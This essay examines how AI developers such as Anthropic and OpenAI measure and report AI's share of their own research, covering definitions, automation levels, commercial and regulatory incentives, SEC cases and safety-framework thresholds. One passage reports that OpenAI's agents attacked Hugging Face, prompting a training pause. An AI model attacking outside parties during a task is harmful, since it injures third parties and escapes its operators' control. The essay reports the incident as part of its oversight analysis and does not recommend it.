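# Why AI developers' reports of how much their staff still matter may be biased, and how to make them believable

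## What is being measured when a developer says how much its staff still add?

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI use their own AI models to build their next models. They give a growing share of this work to AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the leading companies already use their best models this way, often before releasing them to the public. Some developers now publish figures on how far this change has gone. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power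 goes.

Outsiders want these figures because AI that can do most of the research on AI might sharply speed up its own development, while fewer people understand what is happening. But the companies that report the figures have a stake in the answer, since investors and customers like to hear that the AI does nearly everything, while regulators and the public like to hear that people are in charge. It is hard to judge whether a figure is biased in either direction without knowing what it counts, which is often less clear than it seems.

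AI research and development (AI R&D) means all the work of building and improving AI models, from choosing questions to writing code, running experiments and judging results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides this work into engineering and research. Toner and colleagues similarly distinguish two jobs. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, watch it run and fix what breaks. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design the experiments, try to explain odd results and decide which ideas should get computing power.

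It is less clear which work at the margins counts as AI R&D. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes research on safety and security. Toner and colleagues include only work that makes AI more capable, but they count designing and manufacturing better chips. A developer can therefore raise or lower "the percentage of AI R&D that AI does" just by changing which work it counts.

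### Three questions behind one headline

Suppose a developer announces that AI now does 90% of its research. A reader might take this as a measure of how much of the work the AI does, how much faster the company moves because of it, or how much the company would lose if its staff stopped working.

Only the last of these is about the human contribution, meaning what a developer's research would lose if its people stopped doing their part while the AI stayed. We would find the speed-up by comparing the real company with an imaginary one that has the people but no AI, and the human contribution by comparing it with one that has the AI but no people. Nobody has observed either imaginary company, although an experiment that removed people from part of the research process would give a glimpse of the second.

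The loss from removing the AI and the loss from removing the staff don't have to add up to 100%, so the AI can matter more without the staff mattering less. Work on a building site nearly stops if either the crane or its operator is taken away.

### Four ways to count the help

The most useful list of definitions comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post from an AI safety research group. Anthropic had seemed to say that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, made its technical staff four times as productive, and the post's author could not work out what "four times" meant. The candidates were these:

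- Serial labor acceleration. Imagine that everyone at the company works X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, but has no AI help (or only the AI of 2020). The acceleration is the X at which the company would not care whether it had that arrangement or its present one.
- Parallel labor acceleration. Imagine instead that the company has X times as many employees, with the same spread of skills and the same knowledge of the company, and again no AI. X is once more the point of indifference.
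- Current-work acceleration. Take everything the company did last week and ask how many times longer it would have taken without AI.
- The share of work that AI does, for instance the percentage of lines of code it wrote. Any figure of this kind is a share measure.

Quadrupling the number of staff speeds up research much less than making the same staff work four times as fast, because much of the work has to happen in order. For example, someone needs Monday's result before designing Tuesday's experiment. A larger staff also has to spend more time talking to each other.

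A hypothetical week illustrates the less obvious gap between current-work acceleration and serial labor acceleration. An engineer works 40 hours, spending 20 on planning, meetings and checking, and 20 directing agents. The agents write code that would have taken 180 hours to write by hand. Redoing the week without AI would take 20 + 180 = 200 hours, so the current-work acceleration is 5x. The AI's share of the work, measured in hours of hand labor, is 180 out of 200, or 90%.

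But the engineer would never have written most of that code by hand. If 30 hours' worth of it was useful and the rest was unused dashboards, an engineer without AI could match everything of value in 20 + 30 = 50 hours, a serial labor acceleration of 1.25x. All three numbers are correct for the same engineer's week.

Real cases are presumably less extreme, but informed observers expect them to point in the same direction. A guess in another Redwood Research post is that even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers probably become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research definitions went further and called both current-work acceleration and share measures relatively useless, since AI changes which work a company takes on. This seems right as a criticism of measuring speed, but it is too harsh on share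 measures in general, because anyone who wants to know whether people still understand the code has a good reason to ask who wrote it.

But even a share is hard to measure. In the invented week, the engineer spent 20 hours telling agents what to do, and the calculation counted none of them as a contribution. Redwood Research points out that people may spend a lot of time learning enough about a problem to instruct the AI, and that it is unclear how to count this time.

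### The automation levels

A finer kind of share measure grades how independently AI does each task. The usual scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a June 2026 newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. Economists use it to estimate which jobs AI might affect, but its entries are too broad to track AI research. The post therefore lists more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Anthropic later adopted the scale for its own reporting, with the levels labelled AL0 to AL5.

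| Automation level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| AL0, no AI | AI plays no part or adds nothing. |
| AL1, marginal | AI is handy now and then for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing a text. The work, and who does it, stays the same. |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task. A person mostly drives, and reviews everything. |
| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks while a person directs it closely, makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. |
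| AL4, leads | AI completes most of the task from start to finish on a high-level request. A person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. |
| AL5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. |

The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most for reading current reports. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays Anthropic's example of "AI leads". A data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer gives the failure report to Claude, Anthropic's model, and tells it to fix the failure. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, fixes any new problems, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. The same job would count as "AI collaborates" if the engineer had read the logs, chosen among possible causes and asked Claude for each piece of the repair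 in turn.

Plenty of work falls between these two descriptions, and it is unclear how closely a person must direct the AI before the AI no longer counts as leading. According to 吕, Anthropic concedes that the boundary is subjective and that comparing developers would require a common method and outside verification. Epoch AI's authors likewise call their ratings "quite subjective", and Epoch AI publishes the newsletter as their opinions, which it does not necessarily share.

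To say that some percentage of all AI R&D has reached AL4, a developer must also decide how much weight to give each task. It could weight all tasks equally, or by staff hours, money, or importance, and each choice gives a different percentage. Small tasks are probably easier to hand over entirely to AI, so weighting all tasks equally would tend to overstate how much of the work AI does.

Even a carefully rated automation level doesn't measure how much the person contributes. At AL4 a person approves the results, but the level is the same whether that person catches a ruinous mistake every week or clicks "approve" on work that was always fine.

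### A 5x speed-up that depends entirely on people

Simple arithmetic shows how far apart a share and a human contribution can be. Take a project that used to need 100 hours of work, one step after another. AI takes over 90 of those hours and does them ten times faster, in 9 hours. The remaining 10 hours, say choosing the question and judging the result, stay with people at the old speed. The project now takes 19 hours. As a fraction of the original time,

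1 / (0.1 + 0.09) ≈ 5.3,

so the whole goes about 5.3 times faster. If the people leave, it stops, because nobody does the last tenth. The AI's share is 90%, and the loss without people is 100%.

Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. When part of a process gets faster, the rest takes up a larger share of the total time. The steps that staff still do took a tenth of the project's time before the AI arrived, and now take 10 hours out of 19. Staff have therefore become more of a constraint even as their share of the original tasks has shrunk. Making the AI another ten times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 5.3x to about 9.2x, and no AI, however fast, could push it past 10x while those 10 hours remain.

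Experts disagree about how well this example describes a real developer. It assumes a fixed list of tasks, a tenth of which AI cannot do at all. Toner and colleagues found that experts work from several different assumptions and often talk past each other as a result. Some expect bottlenecks of this kind to last. Others think faster progress will soon produce AI that can do the last tenth too, at which point the ceiling disappears and the human contribution falls towards nothing. In another view, which the workshop report calls the "expanding pie", people keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so they stay central however many of their old tasks they give up. In that case, a developer could report each year that AI does a larger share of any fixed task list, even though its staff remain just as hard to do without.

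### From faster staff to faster AI progress

Speeding up the staff does not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because research also needs computing power ("compute") for experiments. An engineer who writes code four times faster still waits for the same machines. Redwood Research's post offers a rough conversion:

research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Here "labor" is the serial labor acceleration and "compute" is the growth in computing power for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so if both inputs grow fourfold, research goes four times as fast. If only labor grows fourfold, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast.

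One more step remains. The author reckons that about two thirds of AI progress comes from research, in the form of better algorithms, and one third from simply using more compute to train each model. Faster staff help only with the first part, so overall progress goes up by

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75x.

The post gives about 5.3x as the labor acceleration that would double overall progress. By coincidence, the bottleneck example also gives 5.3x. Suppose the task list in that example would have been the same without AI, so that its 5.3x counts as serial labor acceleration. Then one company could truthfully report that AI does 90% of the work, that its staff work 5.3 times faster, that research runs 2.5 times faster and that AI progress has doubled.

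The exponents are guesses by one researcher, who acknowledges this and calls 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order. With 0.7 on labor, a 4x acceleration yields about 2.1x overall progress; with 0.3, it yields about 1.3x. The shape of the formula is also uncertain. It lets extra labor make up for scarce compute without a hard limit, whereas some rival formulas have a ceiling, and the researcher trusts it only for increases below about thirtyfold.

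This matters because Anthropic treats a doubling of overall progress as its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when it assesses the risks of automated research. The company estimated that reaching the threshold would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. If the observed gain was a serial labor acceleration of 4x, the threshold would require 40x. Redwood Research puts the requirement at around 5x, and interprets a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying around 8x. Perhaps Anthropic has a very different theory of how research works, or perhaps its "4x" was never a serial labor acceleration and the two sides are estimating different quantities. An outsider cannot tell which from the published statement alone.

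### Misleading, biased or just uncertain

The owner of the earlier project, which used to take 100 hours and now takes 19, could truthfully announce that AI does 90% of the work, that human work fills more than half the time of every project, or that no project finishes without a person's judgment. A reader of the first statement may wrongly conclude that the staff hardly matter, and a reader of either of the others may wrongly conclude that little has changed.

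So a report can mislead in two directions. A developer overstates automation when it reports that AI does more, or people add less, than is true. It overstates human control when it reports that people add or decide more than is true. It can have much the same effect as either by choosing a convenient measure and letting readers mistake it for another. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking many metrics together because no single one follows automation or its effects perfectly. That would also help here, because a developer that publishes a share, a speed-up and a record of how its researchers spend their time is less able to pick the flattering one.

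Even so, a doubtful figure isn't necessarily biased, because sometimes the evidence doesn't settle the question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and still reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings. Its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put the evidence together. This shared difficulty suggests that a vague or unstable number from a developer may only reflect how hard the question is.

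An uncertain report may be too high or too low, so over many such reports the errors should roughly cancel. A biased report errs in a predictable direction, usually the one that suits whoever wrote it, and more reports from the same source don't correct the error. This can happen without anyone lying, because a team that sincerely believes in its product may think the most impressive measure is the most natural one to use.

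But uncertainty makes bias easier to hide. Using alternative exponents, Redwood Research converted the same 4x into anything from 1.3x to 2.1x overall progress. A developer that publishes that whole range, with the assumptions behind each end, is reporting its uncertainty, but publishing only the end it likes is biased, even if that number later turns out to be right.

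## Why would a developer overstate how much its AI does?

A developer that can choose among several defensible figures has reason to publish the one its audience will reward. Investors, customers, recruits and even some policymakers often reward the figure that shows the most automation.

### Investors pay for growth that hasn't happened yet

A share's price depends on what investors expect the company to earn in future, so a small change in expected growth can change the price a lot. The simplest textbook formula, for a company whose payouts grow at a steady rate forever, is

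value = next year's payout / (r − g),

where r is the yearly return that investors demand and g is the growth rate. Suppose the payout is $1 billion and r is 10%. At 5% growth the company is worth $20 billion, and at 7.5% it is worth $40 billion. No AI developer grows this steadily, but the formula shows why evidence about future growth is so valuable to a company with little profit today. If AI is speeding up a developer's research, investors have a reason to raise g.

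Anthropic fits this description well. In a June 2026 analyst note, PitchBook (2026) said the company had yet to generate any free cash flow overall. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's reading of the share-offering prospectus (Mowshowitz, 2026), put cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, which is small beside a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Mowshowitz also described the core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and trains its own successors. By this account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A figure for how much of its research AI does therefore comes close to measuring progress on the business plan.

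Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, argued that the offering makes sense only to people who think Anthropic is about to win a race to superintelligence. This is probably too strong, since a company can earn a lot from ordinary software, but investors who do think so would care very much about automation figures.

The timing of one Anthropic report suggests that a planned stock listing may give a developer a motive to overstate. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Later that week it published *When AI builds itself*, which reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Fortune (2026) presented the two events together. *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that the public prospectus followed on October 26. At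 that point Anthropic planned to list its shares on the Nasdaq later in the year.

OpenAI has similar reasons to impress investors. It closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that observers expect its own share offering in 2027.

These dates show that the motive existed, but not that it affected any figure. A company that spends many months preparing to sell shares will publish a lot in that time. Securities law also punishes false statements to investors, which should discourage inventing figures more than selecting flattering ones that are true.

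### Customers buy the same agents

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the coding agents that they say have changed their own work. The investment site InterCapital put the annualized revenue of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. A company considering Claude Code will want to know what happens when engineers use it heavily for a long time. Few have used it longer than Anthropic's own engineers, so the company's internal figures serve as a testimonial. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* made this point about *When AI builds itself*, noting that Anthropic was selling Claude as a productivity revolution while warning where it could lead.

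OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) includes a less obvious example. It measures researchers' use of agents in dollars, at the API prices that outside customers pay. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. List prices are a reasonable way to add up the use of different models, but they also make a customer who spends $50 a day feel far behind.

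Customers can try the product, so they will soon notice if an agent keeps breaking their code, despite any testimonials. But they can't test whether the agent has sped up Anthropic's research, so exaggerating that speedup is much safer for the seller than exaggerating what the agent will do on customers' own machines.

### Recruits and rivals want to know who leads

The recruiting motive is supported more by reasoning than by evidence. Ambitious researchers presumably want to work where the best tools are, and a high automation figure suggests that a developer has them. The figure could also put researchers off if it suggests that the company will soon stop needing them.

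By presenting automation as a way for each employee to do more, a developer can excite recruits without making them feel replaceable. For example, in one of the futures that Anthropic described in *When AI builds itself*, people still set the direction of research, and a company of 100 could do the work of 100,000.

There is a public example of developers being compared with their rivals. When Anthropic released its September figures, 吕 wrote in a Yicai headline that the pressure to be transparent now fell on OpenAI and other competitors. OpenAI also says it wants its own report to encourage a norm of disclosure. Such a norm would be useful, but once several companies publish figures, journalists and investors will rank them, and no company wants to be ranked last.

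A developer may not need to exaggerate, because readers sometimes do it instead. OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor. This counts running time, so with an eight-hour workday it means that agents ran for about 25 hours, usefully or not, for each day a person worked. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) turned this into more than three days of research *output* for every human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explained more carefully that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. But OpenAI gains from Kahn's reading even though it never made that claim.

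### A deadline that OpenAI set and graded itself

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two goals: an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared the first goal met "according to our measurements". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI itself had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

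OpenAI used "research intern" to mean an AI system that people direct and that can complete "well-defined research tasks", some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. This definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, how much direction is allowed, or who decides that a task is well defined.

OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the claim under the published definition, because an intern may receive direction. OpenAI could have declared success whether agents had needed help with 10% of those tasks or 90%.

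The goal may have sounded more demanding beforehand. Six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* described a system that would run experiments autonomously, analyze data and make small scientific discoveries. That was a second-hand summary, so the stronger wording may have been the site's own. Human interns also work under supervision, so OpenAI's definition is a fairly natural one. Nobody outside the company could see exactly how it had originally defined the goal, so it is hard to show that OpenAI later relaxed it.

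A developer has more reason to say it met a deadline than to admit it missed one. Everyone notices a missed deadline, and it makes the developer's next promise less believable, while a claim of success based on a lenient standard is almost impossible to refute. The stakes will be higher in March 2028, when "automated AI researcher" will need a definition too.

In OpenAI's defense, much of the report is more modest than the milestone claim. OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with its usage figures, that its measurements are preliminary, and that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. A company interested only in boasting would have left these caveats out. But they don't show whether OpenAI met its intern goal, and the milestone shows very little about what OpenAI would lose without its staff.

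### Automation as an argument for rules

A developer that wants regulation, or a slower pace of AI development, has a reason to overstate how much its AI does. If AI already does most of the research on AI, governments may have little time left to act, so a high automation figure makes the developer's request seem more urgent. People usually expect the opposite bias, in which a company plays down the dangers of its product to avoid regulation.

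Both companies have presented figures and requests together. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* follows its automation figures with a proposal for slowing AI development. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wanted a mechanism that would let leading developers in several countries agree to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Fortune described the proposal less precisely, as a call for an industrywide pause.

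OpenAI published its September figures on the same day as an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Kahn reported that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace and wanted today's voluntary safety rules made mandatory and enforced by outside auditors. In its own report, OpenAI asked for a law requiring developers to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

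However, these developers are asking for audits, which would take up their time, and for a pause, which would delay products that bring in billions of dollars. A company that cared only about money would presumably keep quiet, so their requests are some evidence that their leaders believe what they say.

How strongly a developer's request for a slowdown law counts as evidence depends on what the developer stands to lose by making it. It risks little until a legislature seems likely to pass the law. Anthropic also makes its slowdown conditional on everyone else joining in, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that the company won't slow down alone. If all developers slow down together, whoever is ahead may well stay ahead.

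Actions are better evidence than requests, and OpenAI did pause some of the training of its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. But even a real restriction can hold a developer back less than it appears to. In August, OpenAI placed extra security limits on work with its Astra model. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, but work on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the drop.

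But a developer can be biased without lying. Leaders who sincerely fear that AI research is about to run out of control may well pick the most alarming measure, so for this motive, sincerity may even make the bias worse. The reply is therefore decent evidence against cynicism but quite weak evidence against bias.

### When the AI was mostly people

Some companies have gone much further than choosing a flattering measure, by crediting AI with work that people were secretly doing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, has acted in two such cases.

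Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In a settled order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (January 2025), the SEC found that Presto had misled investors between November 2021 and May 2023. Presto claimed "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer, where the system ran on another company's technology. It also claimed "non-intervention" rates above 95% and told investors in five filings that the product eliminated human order taking.

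In the original version of Presto's own technology, software turned customers' speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. In a more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, people still entered about 70% of orders.

Presto could report its "non-intervention" rate because it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. An order entered entirely by a worker in Manila would still count as having no intervention. Even by this measure, Presto later disclosed that its own technology averaged 85% and reached 95% or more at only certain restaurants.

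Presto's executives knew the terms were a problem. One warned colleagues in October 2022 that "automation rate" wrongly implied nobody was supervising. Another complained three months later that the company was quoting 95% to investors while the AI was doing "NONE of the work". Presto corrected the record only after learning of the SEC's investigation.

The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but did not fine it, after considering its finances and cooperation. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. Presto Automation (2025) announced the sale of its assets that same January, and the business continued as a private company with $18 million of new capital.

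The second case, against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, is more serious and still unproven. Saniger told investors the app used AI to complete purchases on any shopping website without human help. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked in February 2020 how often a person had to step in, and Saniger answered that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. The SEC alleges that workers were completing virtually all orders by hand, and that in June 2021, as a funding round closed, an employee told Saniger the automation rate was "essentially zero".

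The SEC also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations so that test purchases would go through, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose orders they should complete promptly. Nate raised more than $42 million and shut down in January 2023.

Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges in parallel. They allege that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the real automation rate and told staff the data was a trade secret (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*).

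Saniger has pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) reported in June that both cases were still at an early stage, with a conference in the criminal case set for November 5. The firm called it the first AI disclosure case to head toward trial instead of a settlement.

*Evolution of AI washing enforcement*, by the law firm White & Case, contrasts the charges with an SEC settlement from four months earlier, evidently Presto's. That settlement was based on negligence and carried no financial penalty, even though the facts were similar.

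It would be unfair to equate Anthropic's and OpenAI's research figures with Presto's and Nate's claims. Presto and Nate hid the people doing the work, whereas OpenAI reports that its agents often need help. Customers also use Claude and OpenAI's models every day and know that they can write code. Finally, an investigator can find out who typed in an order by watching, but there may be no definite answer to how much of a discovery was the AI's, even for the people who made it.

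But a developer could repeat Presto's trick with the definition in research, even without a hidden call center. A developer that counts human interventions must decide whether to include writing the instructions, checking the result, and throwing away a failed run and starting again. If it leaves all of these out, an agent that depends on people at every stage could still have a high non-intervention rate.

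## Why would a developer overstate how much its people do?

A developer can also gain by making its staff look more important than they are. Investors may like AI that improves itself, but a company that seems to have it can face opposition from regulators, voters and its own researchers. The most direct pressure comes from rules developers wrote for themselves.

### Thresholds for automated research

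A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all include thresholds for AI that automates or speeds up AI research.

| Developer and threshold | What counts as crossing it | What it triggers |
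|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Outside review, if the public risk report leaves out important information; delays in some competitive situations |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
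| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security; a safety case (an argument that the risk is acceptable) before release or high-risk internal use |
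| Google, automation level 1 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Still stronger security, which Google recommends for the whole field; the same safety case |

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still rating models High or Critical in November.

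Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as a doubling of the rate at which overall AI capabilities grow. In its example of a normal year, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9x. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81x. Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest it saw over at least three model generations without much help from AI. The definition also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

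Under these definitions, a developer that exaggerates the human contribution can avoid crossing a threshold. If Anthropic's models could replace all but a few of its researchers, they would still fail the replacement test. If progress had doubled, Anthropic could stay below the threshold by crediting most of the gain to new hires or new data centers. Even an honest assessor would struggle to tell how much of the gain came from each source.

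Anthropic has narrowed the acceleration test twice since rewriting its policy in February 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity, which is much easier to double. In July it added that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. For example, new ideas might become so hard to find that progress without AI would fall to half its old speed, while AI kept it at the old speed. Removing the AI would then halve the company's progress, but the company could truthfully report that it was below the threshold.

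Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch progress that speeds itself up, and a steady rate may stay steady. This is sensible, and Anthropic published both changes. But both made it easier to report "not yet", and a reader who takes that to mean people still do most of the research could be badly wrong.

The developers' thresholds are also very far apart. In Redwood Research's rough model, with compute held fixed, staff must work about 5.3 times faster for AI progress to double. For progress to go five times as fast, roughly what OpenAI's Critical level requires, they would have to work about 34 times faster:

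2/3 × 34^0.55 + 1/3 ≈ 5.

This is slightly outside the range in which the model's author trusts it, so the 34 may be unreliable. But a company could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far below OpenAI's Critical one. Google doesn't give a number.

### What a developer gains from "not yet"

Each developer judges for itself whether it has crossed its threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", and may rely on data about how much AI has accelerated its own work. Google argues that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience is a good guide to what its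 models can do.

This is a fair argument for using internal data, but not for letting the same company interpret it alone. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the framework as an improvement overall but criticizes its limited accountability to outsiders. According to the critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, outside bodies helped evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none evaluated it for self-improvement.

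OpenAI could gain a lot by finding that it was below the Critical level. If it found that it had reached that level, it would have to halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards, while its rivals carried on. OpenAI has since repeated that it will slow or stop work it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Safeguards are expensive even without a halt. Constantin reported that the new monitoring OpenAI introduced in August added about 20% to its computing costs.

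Anthropic would lose less by reporting that it had crossed the threshold under its current policy than under an older version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the older version included a commitment to pause. The current version commits Anthropic to delay only in particular situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model. In that situation, Anthropic would have to delay only if it concluded both that it had crossed the threshold and that it was well ahead.

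Even honest staff may answer "not yet" when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. That answer lets everyone carry on with their work, while "yes" creates expensive obligations and may stop projects that colleagues care about. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold, for fully automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked.

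Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, which is roughly what crossing the threshold would have required. This is a good way to reduce the temptation, because a developer that has already done the work gains less from a favorable finding. The current policy no longer has an entry-level threshold, although Anthropic writes that adding an earlier one may be sensible.

In a November 2026 amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic said that it may soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration. The amendment is cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI safety organization Apollo Research. The disclosure is some evidence that Anthropic isn't determined to look safely below its threshold, but a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it leaves out a known risk, and saying "may soon" doesn't trigger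 any safeguards.

### Governments and the public

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

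Developers therefore know that officials can take their best products off the market for weeks. A report that AI is building AI while few people follow what is happening could give officials a reason to do so again. Members of Congress have also proposed rules. Pistillo and colleagues cite a bipartisan bill to monitor self-improving AI systems, introduced in August 2026, and an AI Kill Switch Act introduced in July. A developer that wants to avoid such rules has reason to emphasize how much its staff do, while one that wants them has reason to emphasize its AI.

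Voters' concern about AI gives politicians a reason to act. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), from the polling center AP-NORC, reported that 64% of US adults held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), from Our World in Data, cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These questions were about AI in general, but people who already think it is moving too fast probably won't be reassured to hear that AI now speeds up its own development.

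OpenAI also lists "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among its priorities in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. If it later reported that its people had become marginal, it would be admitting that it had failed at one of them.

### Worried staff and curious rivals

A developer may also overstate how much its people do to protect staff morale, though there is less direct evidence for this motive. It needs its researchers this year even if it expects to replace many of them in two years. If it tells them that they now add little, some will leave, and the best ones can leave most easily. It may also face public anger about jobs, since its customers' employees will wonder whether their own jobs are next.

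Employees are uneasy about the pace of AI development as well as their own jobs. Pistillo and colleagues cite an open statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. Managers who want to keep uneasy employees have a reason to assure them that humans are still in control.

Employees can also introduce bias. Developers often learn how much AI does by asking the people who use it, and someone who fears being replaced has a reason to emphasize the parts of the job that only a person can do. But employees who own shares may profit if investors believe AI does much of the work, so it isn't clear in which direction their answers are biased.

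Competition gives developers another reason to keep quiet about automation. A developer that has found a way to make AI choose good experiments would rather its competitors didn't know that this works. That information could be extremely valuable if, as Anthropic has suggested, an early advantage in AI that helps build its successors could grow into a lasting lead. Toner and colleagues warn that AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company.

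A developer protecting a secret will more often stay silent than lie, but selective silence can also mislead. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in half of a company's research and 30% in the other half. If the company describes only the second half because it is less sensitive, readers will conclude that AI does 30% of the work, when the true share is 60%.

### Who owns what the AI makes

Copyright and patent law also give developers a reason to record what people did. US copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler could not register a picture with an AI system listed as its only author. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

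People can own the copyright in work they make with AI's help, but they must contribute some of the expression themselves, for instance by creatively modifying or arranging what the AI produced. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing prompts alone doesn't give a person enough control over the result to count as its author, at least with the tools then available.

Copyright could matter to a company like Anthropic, which reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company merges. If engineers only told Claude what the code should do, Anthropic may have no copyright in much of it. To claim copyright, Anthropic would want evidence that people selected, arranged or rewrote the code.

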